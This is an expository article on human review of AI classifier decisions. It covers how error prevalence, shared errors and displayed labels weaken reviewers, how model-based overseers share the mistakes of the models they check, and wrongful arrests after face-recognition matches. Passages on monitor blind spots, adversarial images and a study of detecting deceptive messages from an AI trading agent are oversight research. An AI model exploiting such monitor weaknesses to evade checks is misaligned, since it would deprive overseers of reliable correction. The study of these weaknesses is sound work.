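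Still, the direction of the change is what we would expect from higher prevalence. It suggests that reviewers who know their cases were selected as suspicious will miss fewer dangerous cases and raise more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how burdensome a recall is. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues add that half is an extremely high share of cancers, even for a list of high-risk patients, so the shift would probably be smaller in practice.

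### Do ambiguous cases keep reviewers alert?

A defender of human confirmation can reply that most of this does not apply to the ambiguous band, where errors are not rare. In the Google DeepMind study, about 40 per cent of the deferred labels were wrong, compared with 12 per cent of all labels. A reviewer with $d' = 2$ who aims to make the fewest errors should catch about 79 per cent of wrong labels when 40 per cent of labels are wrong, but only about half when 12 per cent are. Deferring only the doubtful cases can therefore help reviewers catch a larger share of errors, as well as save them time.

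This advantage shrinks as the band widens. If an organisation raises its threshold until only 5 per cent of the newly added labels are wrong, the same reviewer should catch about 32 per cent of the errors among them. A manager who sends reviewers more and more cases to be safe makes errors rarer among those cases, so reviewers become more likely to miss them.

Errors can also be common while the cases that matter most are rare. Fewer than 1 per cent of the gun alerts forwarded to schools in Baltimore County required a call to the police, so an official who cancelled every alert would almost always be right. But the official might also cancel the rare alert that shows a real gun. A high error rate does nothing to keep people watchful for that case, and may make them less watchful. Similarly, an ambiguous band might contain hundreds of familiar errors and one of a kind that reviewers have never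 seen. They would probably miss it, as the players missed the rarest items in the airport game.

Bainbridge argues that a designer who automates everything possible leaves people with whatever remains, which she calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought about how to support them. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Skills fade without use, and people more easily recall knowledge they use often. She worried that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

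Her argument is partly reassuring about the ambiguous band. She grants that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. Reviewers of deferred cases are in a similar position, since they make difficult judgements all day. But a reviewer who is rarely needed because the classifier is very accurate gets too little practice. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

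Reviewers learn little from practice on doubtful cases if they never find out the answers. Bainbridge held that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback. A plant operator can usually see whether an adjustment worked, but a moderator may never learn whether a decision was right, and a radiologist may wait two years to find out that a woman had cancer after all.

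Reviewers who see only doubtful cases also lose touch with ordinary ones. In the blood-cell experiment, the professionals changed their criterion less than the novices did when blasts became rarer, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that the professionals' experience, gained in their normal work, had steadied them. A newcomer who has only judged borderline cells would have less to compare them with. Bainbridge's evidence comes from control rooms, so it's uncertain how quickly such skills would fade in a radiologist or moderator. The concern seems greatest for people who start the job after the classifier has taken over the easy cases.

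Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. Reviewers could similarly judge some clear cases as well as the doubtful ones, but this would make errors rarer again. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 deferred cases with 40 wrong labels, mixed with 100 clear cases with two wrong labels. Errors now make up 21 per cent of the queue, and if the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of case apart, the best catch rate at $d' = 2$ falls from 79 to about 63 per cent. Keeping the clear cases in a separate session should avoid most of this loss, but perhaps not all. In the blood-cell experiment, people who had become reluctant to say "blast" while blasts were rare stayed reluctant in the next session, when half the cells were blasts again and they got no feedback.

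## When do reviewer and classifier fail on the same cases?

We can't tell from the net gain of about 30 sentences in the Google DeepMind study how many wrong labels people corrected and how many right ones they made wrong. Both numbers depend on error overlap, which is how much more often the reviewer and classifier are wrong on the same cases than expected by chance.

### Counting joint errors

Suppose that the reviewer judges each case without seeing the machine label. Let $p_c$ be the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong and $p_r$ the share that the reviewer gets wrong. Then

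$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_c\,p_r + C,$$

where $C$ is the covariance of their errors. If the errors are independent, $C$ is zero and the product $p_c\,p_r$ gives the whole answer. A positive $C$ means that they fail together more often than chance would produce. The correlation $\phi$ ("phi") puts this on a standard scale:

$$\phi = \frac{C}{\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)\,p_r(1-p_r)}}.$$

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if reviewer and classifier are wrong on exactly the same cases. The catch rate follows from the same quantities:

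$$\text{catch rate} = (1-p_r) - \frac{C}{p_c}.$$

The reviewer's overall accuracy equals the catch rate only when there is no overlap. Overlap also reduces the share of correct labels that the reviewer overturns, to $p_r - C/(1-p_c)$.

With independent errors, the people in the DeepMind study would have corrected about 79 of the 111 wrong labels and made about 49 right ones wrong. With $\phi = 0.4$, they would have corrected 54 and made 24 wrong. The net gain is 30 in both cases because the people's answers replaced the labels, so the final errors were the people's errors.

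Overlap between the classifier's and reviewer's errors changes the outcome when either can block an action. Suppose a command runs only if both approve it, and the classifier misses 10 per cent of dangerous commands and the reviewer misses 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, 2 per cent of dangerous commands run. If their errors are correlated with $\phi = 0.4$, 6.8 per cent run.

A low $\phi$ can be misleading if the reviewer and the classifier differ greatly in accuracy. If a classifier is wrong on 2 per cent of cases and a reviewer is wrong on 20 per cent, including all the classifier's errors, $\phi$ is only 0.29, but the catch rate is zero. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, when they would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, yet $\phi$ is only 0.09. An organisation should therefore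 look at the catch rate as well.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two judges can make related mistakes even when they work separately, though people often assume otherwise. Engineers once assumed that mistakes would be unrelated in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), showed why this assumption usually fails.

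Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \text{mean}(\theta^2) = (\text{mean}\,\theta)^2 + \text{variance}(\theta).$$

The covariance of the two programs' failures therefore equals the variance in difficulty. It is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard.

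The same holds for people judging images. Suppose reviewers are wrong 10 per cent of the time on half of the images and 50 per cent of the time on the other half. Each reviewer is wrong on 30 per cent overall, so if their errors were independent, two reviewers would both be wrong on 9 per cent. Even if they never speak to each other, they are both wrong on 13 per cent, the average of 1 per cent on the easier half and 25 per cent on the harder half.

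Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how misleading the independence assumption can be. They imagined programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with nearly all of the failures on about 1 per cent of inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With failures concentrated as they assumed, reaching that rate would take 17 programs. They chose those figures for illustration, since nobody had yet measured how difficulty varies. But the example shows that errors can be rare without being independent.

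Their result is an average over many possible pairs, and two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs. A reviewer and a classifier also differ more than two programmers do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI systems that write and test software, adapts the formula to this situation. Each party has its own difficulty function, and the overlap is the covariance between the two. The covariance is positive if both find the same cases hard. It can be negative if the cases the classifier finds hard are easy for people, as a clarinet is for a music teacher, and the two then fail together less often than independence would predict.

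### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the same specification for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

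Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and some were shared between programs from the two universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought these faults came from gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical methods, not from the specification, which earlier use had already helped to correct.

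Programs that shared a misconception could still fail on different inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one fail on the same input only eight times, because the programs otherwise differed. Two reviewers with the same wrong idea about what a rifle looks like may likewise make different mistakes if they look at different parts of the picture.

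The experiment covered a single small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming disputed its findings, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had claimed only that calculations that assume versions fail independently could overstate the method's reliability, not that the method was useless.

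A recent repetition of the experiment supports both halves of that position. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI systems write 48 programs to the same specification and ran a million tests. They again found many failures shared between programs, and traced many of these to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Even so, taking the majority answer from groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so a second judge can still remove many errors even when its own overlap with the first's.

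### People and models on 3,957 questions

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap between people and AI models on tasks that resemble the supervision of AI. Rishub Jain led both this study and the DeepMind study. The researchers assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some asked whether an AI system's last message was deceptive, some asked whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and others tested factual knowledge, reasoning and cultural knowledge. Each question was answered by at least three of 416 online raters, who worked without AI help, and the researchers used the most common answer.

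The main comparison was with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the share of questions in each group and, in brackets, the share expected if errors were independent.

| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.8% (40.8%) | 15.5% (24.5%) | 65.3% |
| Model wrong | 12.7% (21.7%) | 22.0% (13.0%) | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

People and the model were both wrong on 22.0 per cent of the questions, 1.7 times the 13.0 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The covariance is 9 percentage points and $\phi$ is about 0.39, compared with the 0.41 the paper gives for the questions it set aside for testing. People were right on 62.5 per cent of all questions but on only 36.7 per cent of those the model got wrong. An organisation that expected reviewers to catch 62.5 per cent of the model's errors would overestimate the catch rate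 by about 26 percentage points.

Mixing easy and hard datasets doesn't seem to be the main cause of the overlap here, although Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies that it would produce some by itself. About four fifths of the covariance remains when we calculate it separately within each dataset, using the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for the test questions. On the household robot tasks, for example, people were right 85 per cent of the time overall but on only about 46 per cent of the tasks that Sonnet got wrong.

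These figures probably don't carry over to a working system. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and they didn't limit the questions to those the model was unsure of. Some of the 22.0 per cent may also be cases where people and the model gave different wrong answers. In such cases, a reviewer's disagreement would still be a warning, and someone who followed it up might find the right answer.

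The overlap also depended on the type of mistake. On household tasks with explicit instructions, people were good at catching Sonnet's misses but little help with its false alarms. They refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. Among safe tasks, people accepted one that Sonnet refused, while Sonnet accepted 15 that people refused.

The pattern reversed for messages from an AI trading agent that had received insider tips. People cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet had called deceptive, but Sonnet found four deceptive messages that people missed, while people found none that Sonnet had missed. It might make sense to review only the "safe" labels in the first task and only the "deceptive" labels in the second. But the researchers found these patterns after looking at the results, and some of the counts are very small, so the patterns would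 need to be confirmed on a new sample.

### Choosing whom to believe

An all-knowing referee who picked the right answer whenever either people or Sonnet had it would reach 78.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone. That is a large possible gain, even though people and Sonnet often fail on the same questions. To achieve it, a system has to predict, without knowing the answers, which questions people will do better on.

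Shi and colleagues tried many ways of using confidence to divide questions between people and a model. They estimated the model's confidence from its statements or from how often five sampled answers agreed, and in some versions adjusted the scores to improve calibration. Depending on the rule, they gave a question to people if the model's confidence was below a threshold, if people were more confident than the model, or if a statistical model of both confidences favoured people. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing of people with a model. Even when they kept the best-performing rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of people alone or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

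That comparison is demanding because the "better single source" is whichever of people or model turned out to be more accurate on that dataset, which an organisation may not know in advance. The results for all 3,163 test questions together are slightly better, but still poor. The best rule, which used the agreement among sampled answers, raised accuracy from 67.0 per cent for Sonnet alone to 68.0 per cent, while the referee would have reached 79.1 per cent.

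The threshold rule most closely resembles human confirmation of ambiguous cases. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the classifier, a threshold fitted on separate questions sent only 54 of the 3,163 questions to people. People corrected 15 of Gemini's errors, although they had the right answer to 418 questions that it got wrong. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points.

Many of the errors people could have corrected were confident ones. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while people had the right one. Low confidence also did not reliably indicate that people would do better. When people and Sonnet disagreed on questions where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people were right more often on cultural knowledge (33 against 17), but Sonnet was right more often on reasoning (17 against 11).

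The researchers also tested Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model whose internal workings they could inspect. They trained probes, small programs that read the model's internal activity and predict whether its answer is right, and tried two methods that retrain part of the model to estimate its own reliability. None of these consistently beat whichever was better, people or Qwen.

Another probe used Qwen's internal state before Qwen answered to predict whether people would do better. It sent 95.8 per cent of the questions to people, and this combination of Qwen and people got 13 more right than people alone. By the paper's figures, choosing perfectly between Qwen and people on each question would have gained about 330.

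### Why the errors overlap

An organisation that finds a high overlap needs to know the cause, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

Reviewer and classifier may fail on the same cases because both have the same poor evidence, such as a blurred frame. An organisation can test for this by giving reviewers evidence the classifier lacked, such as a sharper picture. If they then correct many more of the wrong labels, poor evidence was a large part of the problem. Reviewers with poor evidence also tend to disagree with each other or report low confidence.

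Sometimes the evidence is clear but misleading. A good replica pistol looks like a gun to both software and people, so reviewers may all confidently agree on the wrong answer. A second reviewer looking at the same picture would be little help. Only a different kind of evidence, such as the object's weight, would settle the question. Face searches inherently have this problem because the software picks out the faces most similar to the photograph.

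Researchers have also made such images on purpose. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that photographs altered to mislead several image classifiers also pushed people toward the wrong answer when they saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second. In a 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked. When asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, for example, people were more likely than chance to choose the one altered to make a classifier label it a cat. This effect is much weaker than being fooled, since people could still see what the pictures showed. The results suggest that a human reviewer is not a complete safeguard against deliberate manipulation, particularly when in a hurry.

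A third cause is a mistake that reviewers and classifier both learned in training. Suppose the people who labelled a classifier's training images believed that a certain type of harmless mole was dangerous. The classifier learns the mistake, and reviewers with the same education repeat it. If the organisation also takes its reference labels from similar people, its tests will count the shared mistake as a correct answer, and the measured overlap between the reviewers' and classifier's errors will be too low. Reviewers with a different background might expose the problem, but a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a biopsy, is a better check.

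Evidence about software suggests that learning from the same material can lead to the same errors. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models, at least 62 per cent of which had security flaws. The models made broadly the same errors, which he attributes to the flawed human code they had learned from. A programmer who learned from the same code may miss those errors. Shared testing could have a similar effect. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make individual programs more reliable while possibly making them less diverse. Training reviewers on the classifier's training examples might likewise make them more reliable but less different from the classifier.

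Seeing the machine's label can also create overlap by drawing the reviewer toward the classifier's mistake. As Ghanem points out, a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. This is the easiest cause to test for, because an organisation can hide the label on a random share of cases and compare the results. Bondi and colleagues made this comparison in the wildlife experiment and found that wrong labels lowered people's accuracy. Shi and colleagues' raters also corrected fewer of the models' errors when they saw the models' suggestions, though the researchers did not randomly assign them to conditions.

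Finally, some of the overlap may not be real. If the reference label is wrong, a reviewer and a classifier who both give the right answer will appear to have failed together. Shi and colleagues required datasets to have at least 90 per cent accurate labels, so up to a tenth could be wrong. If a tenth were wrong, and both people and model were right on all of those cases, label errors would account for 10 of the 22 percentage points on which both seemed to be wrong. The true figure is probably much lower, but the researchers did find doubtful labels when they read individual examples, including one under which a robot should refuse to slice a potato. Before blaming reviewers for a high overlap, an organisation should have someone re-examine a sample of the cases that both reviewers and classifier appeared to get wrong.

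### A second model in the reviewer's place

Some developers replace the human reviewer with another AI model, which is cheaper and doesn't get tired, but its errors may overlap with the classifier's even more than a person's do. On Shi and colleagues' test questions, $\phi$ was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. Gemini and the human raters were almost equally accurate, at 64.9 and 64.6 per cent. Yet people correctly answered about 37 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while Gemini answered only 24 per cent of them correctly.

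Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this problem across many more models. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance alone. Unlike $\phi$, it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

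In one experiment, nine models judged whether other models' written answers to exam-style questions were right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the small Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent. If a judge shares a model's misconceptions, it will accept the answers that result from them.

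Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If it continues, a second model will become less useful as a check as models improve, while the remaining errors become harder for people to find. The study relied on multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, and the correlation doesn't establish that greater capability causes the overlap. The paper also cites earlier work on image recognition in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's, so the advantage of a human reviewer may shrink too.

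Choosing a model from another company may not be enough, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem expects more from tools that work differently, such as programs that check code against fixed rules, although these help only with the kinds of fault they cover.

A second model can also make up for overlap by being more accurate. If $\phi$ stayed at 0.60, a model would need an accuracy of about 74 per cent on Shi and colleagues' questions to correct as many of Sonnet's errors as people did with about 65 per cent. The required accuracy would be lower on tasks where people do badly, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. On those tasks, even a model whose errors overlapped heavily with the classifier's might catch more of the classifier's errors than people do.

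## Why have people confirmed false face recognition matches?

A face search looks through a database for the people who most resemble the person in a photograph. When it finds the wrong person, that person usually looks a lot like the right one, and a reviewer has to notice the difference. Reviewers often miss it, and police in the United States have arrested innocent people as a result.

### From one photograph to a list of candidates

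The search starts with a probe image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera or the photograph on a passport application. Software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with those for every face in a database (the gallery), and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then shows a reviewer the highest-scoring faces, usually in order. The reviewer picks one of these candidates or decides that none is the right person. A passport officer who finds the applicant's face under another name has probably found a fraud. A police reviewer who picks a face has produced a lead, which detectives should check against other evidence.

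A face recognition system returns a list of candidates even when the right person is not in the gallery, unless it discards low scores. When that person is missing, the list contains the strangers who look most like the person in the probe photo, to the algorithm and often to people as well. A person reviews every candidate, so the outcome depends on how often reviewers catch the false matches.

A larger gallery makes the reviewer's job harder because it contains better look-alikes. Let $f$ be the chance that the software wrongly matches the probe to a random stranger, and let $N$ be the number of strangers in the gallery. If the comparisons are independent, the software produces $Nf$ false matches on average, and

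$$P(\text{at least one false match}) = 1-(1-f)^N.$$

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that current software can keep the false match rate $f$ below one in a million on good photographs. At one in a million, the chance of at least one false match is about 2 per cent in a gallery of 24,000 and 63 per cent in a gallery of a million. A gallery of 49 million would produce about 49 false matches. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan used a gallery of that size, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026). The list had 243 candidates and the examiner picked the ninth, so the examiner did not simply accept the software's first choice.

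The formula is only a rough guide, because the women in a gallery add few look-alikes for a man. But Argueta and colleagues observed the same trend when they searched police booking photographs of African-American men for the best look-alike of each of eight people. On a scale where identical images would score 1, the best look-alikes' average similarity score rose from 0.18 in a gallery of 500 images to 0.41 in one of about 24,000. Adding strangers doesn't make two photographs of the same person more alike, so the gap between the right person's score and the best look-alike's shrinks.

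### Passport officers, students and examiners

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists from a real passport search. For each applicant, commercial software found the eight most similar faces among more than a million Australian passport photographs. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. People had up to 18 seconds to find the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

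| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers were right on slightly under 50 per cent of the lists. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on 50 per cent, but would have missed every real match, whereas the officers would have found some. Years in the job made no difference. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, so choosing the right people may matter more than experience.

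The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces, which is the improvement that matters for an innocent person on a police list. They missed about as many real matches as everyone else.

Real passport fraud is much rarer than in the experiment, perhaps one application in 400, so real officers would probably miss more frauds and accuse fewer innocent applicants. The experiment's software is also old, but better software does not necessarily help the reviewer. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Clothier and colleagues in which people did worse with lists from newer algorithms than from older ones. They picked the right person less often when that person was listed, and rejected the whole list less often when the right person was missing.

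The strongest reply to these results is that trained people can do much better. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a 2018 test by Phillips and colleagues in which students had an error rate above 30 per cent and professional groups had one below 10 per cent. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) reports that examiners also outperformed untrained people when one of the two faces was masked.

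However, many people who run searches are not trained examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a 2023 US government report that found only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained staff across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

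### False matches from current software

Edakoth and colleagues tested how well untrained people catch the errors of four current commercial algorithms. They collected pairs of passport-style photographs that an algorithm scored as similar even though they showed different people. Each of 801 volunteers judged nine of these pairs and three pairs of the same person, without seeing any machine label.

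The researchers grouped the false matches by how strict a threshold they would pass. Volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of those that pass only a lenient threshold (which lets through up to one pair of strangers in 1,000) and 21 per cent of those that pass a strict one (at most one in 100,000). Their ability to tell genuine matches from false ones, measured by $d'$, fell from 1.81 to 1.24. They also failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches.

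A strict threshold is still worth having. It lets through about a hundredth as many false matches as a looser one. People accept a share of them about two and a half times as large, so roughly a fortieth as many get past both checks. But a police force that moves from a gallery of a million faces to one of 40 million could lose all of that gain.

The volunteers' task was easier than a police search in some ways, because the photographs were sharp and well lit and people compared one pair at a time instead of a long list. But the researchers chose the highest-scoring false matches in each group, so the results are close to a worst case for such pairs. The results also varied with the software. At the strict setting, people accepted nearly twice as many of one algorithm's false matches as of another's, although the algorithms were about equally accurate.

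### The effect of a displayed match

The volunteers in that experiment judged the faces without help, whereas a police reviewer knows that the software has proposed a match. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured how labels showing a proposed answer affected 343 volunteers, who each judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair. For any given pair, half of them saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels carried no information about whether the faces matched.

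| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A false "same person" label therefore lowered the catch rate from about 81 to 75 per cent. The labels shifted people's criterion but had no clear effect on their sensitivity, which suggests people looked at the faces just as carefully with a label as without one. Whether the label supposedly came from a computer or another person made no difference.

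The effect is fairly small in calm conditions, but two common features of real searches can increase it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people in a hurry relied more on the algorithm. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that Barragan and colleagues found a larger bias when something covered the lower half of the face.

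Other information on the screen can have a larger effect than the software's score. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 people two simulated police searches, each with a picture of a culprit and three candidates, none of whom was the culprit. Even so, 74 per cent of people picked someone in one search and 57 per cent did in the other. Confidence scores that the researchers assigned at random changed how similar people thought the faces were, but not whom they picked. A made-up criminal record did affect whom they picked, and among people who picked someone, 51 per cent chose the candidate with a record of similar crimes, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

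The participants were untrained, and only 14 per cent of them passed the attention check that the researchers had planned to use. Inattention probably weakened the effects of the scores and the criminal record, but it may have increased the number who picked someone at random.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identification cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, later spent more than five months in jail for the crime. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* and Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* base their accounts on the lawsuit she filed in September 2026, so much of what follows is her allegation.

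Police ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, which returned Lipps as a match. Even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured on the card, who might not have been the woman who used it.

West Fargo's police, who held the licence for the software, declined to seek charges based on the match because nothing else supported it. Fargo detective Lucas Heck used the same match to apply for an arrest warrant. According to the lawsuit, he had no independent evidence. No bank employee had identified Lipps, and he had not checked her travel or financial records, which she says would have placed her in Tennessee. She also has a neck tattoo that the woman in the bank's footage lacked.

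According to the lawsuit, Fargo's police presented the match as a positive identification and did not disclose that nobody had verified it. If so, the court that approved the warrant and the US Marshals who arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July had only the match as evidence. Prosecutors dropped all the charges on 24 December. The following March, Fargo's mayor and police acknowledged errors in the investigation.

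A case in Reno, Nevada, shows how little a second person's approval can add. In September 2023, a casino's system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned, and security guards stopped him. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Killinger was carrying a Nevada driving licence with his photograph and a different name, which gave Officer Richard Jager strong evidence against the match. Jager phoned his sergeant, Carl DeSantis, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could establish Killinger's identity. According to the lawsuit, Jager has since testified that the arrest required corroboration and that there was none. EU law will require two people to confirm some matches of this kind, but the second person needs evidence that the first did not have for the extra check to add much.

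### Why an eyewitness adds little

Detectives often look for corroboration by putting the candidate's photograph in a lineup. Because the software picked the candidate for resembling the culprit, an innocent candidate is unusually likely to resemble the person the witness remembers.

Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students, who studied photographs of a "suspect" and then viewed lineups of six faces, one at a time. Some lineups contained the suspect. Others contained the best look-alike that a face search had found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five faces in each lineup were fillers, people who resembled the suspect less closely.

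| Gallery searched | Picked the look-alike | Picked each filler, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 7% |
| 24,000 | 20% | 8% |

When the real suspect was there, the students picked him about 54 per cent of the time. We can use these rates to work out how much a witness's choice should count:

$$\text{odds of guilt after the pick} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pick}\mid\text{culprit})}{P(\text{pick}\mid\text{look-alike})}.$$

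A pick multiplies the odds that the candidate is the culprit by 54/8, or nearly 7, with the smallest gallery, but by only 2.7 with the largest. If a detective starts with a 20 per cent chance, the pick raises it to about 63 per cent with the smallest gallery and 40 per cent with the largest. A pick from a search of millions of faces would probably be even weaker evidence.

The size of the drop is uncertain, because the lineups from the largest gallery used some different suspects and the experiment had only eight suspects. Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence is weak. Students who picked someone were clearly more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but they were not clearly more confident than with the smallest.

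A witness can still provide independent evidence by remembering something that the probe image does not show. In Detroit, a victim picked Porcha Woodruff from a lineup after a face search had led police to her. Woodruff had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit had not mentioned a pregnancy, and that omission should have counted for more than the lineup identification.

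### Known cases and new rules

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University, counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests after face recognition matches by September 2026. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* had reported at least 15 in June. The real number is probably higher, since a case becomes known only if someone learns that police used a face search. Nate Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union says that officers sometimes deliberately leave the search out of their notes.

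The number of crimes solved with face recognition is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch false matches. To measure that, police would have to record how often a list did not contain the culprit and how often the reviewer picked somebody anyway. Supporters of the technology can still point out that 16 arrests are few compared with the number of searches, and that many searches help to solve crimes. A search can give detectives a name they would never have found otherwise, which other evidence can then confirm.

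Some new rules require evidence beyond the match. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from putting a suspect found by face recognition in a lineup unless they have other evidence against that person. Policies in West Fargo and North Dakota forbid officers to rely on a match alone, according to Lipps's lawsuit. Reno's police had no policy on face recognition.

A written policy does not guarantee that officers will look for more evidence. According to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, police policy in Florence, Kentucky, treats matches only as leads, but a detective arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024 based on a match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge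 held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to shield the detective from personal liability, which gives other officers a personal reason to check matches before acting on them.

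## Do confidence scores, explanations or readings of a model's internals help the reviewer?

Along with the case and the machine's label, developers can show a reviewer the classifier's confidence score, an explanation, the sources it used, or a measurement from inside the model. In experiments, this extra information often has not helped. Explanations that make right labels more convincing tend to make wrong labels more convincing too.

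### A test for any aid

A good aid raises the reviewer's accuracy when the machine label is right and does not lower it when the label is wrong. An aid that raises accuracy in the first case but lowers it in the second may help or harm overall, depending on how often the classifier is right, as with the labels in the wildlife experiment. Suppose an aid adds 10 percentage points to the reviewer's accuracy when the label is right and subtracts 15 when it is wrong. It adds 7.5 points on ordinary cases, if the classifier gets 90 per cent of them right, but subtracts 2.5 points on ambiguous cases, if the classifier gets half of them right. A developer who tests an explanation only on ordinary cases could therefore approve one that makes reviewers less accurate on ambiguous ones.

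When there are only two categories, the catch rate is the reviewer's accuracy on the items the AI labeled wrongly. An aid can raise overall accuracy while lowering the catch rate, so we need both figures to know whether reviewers catch errors better.

### Ten versions of one fact-check

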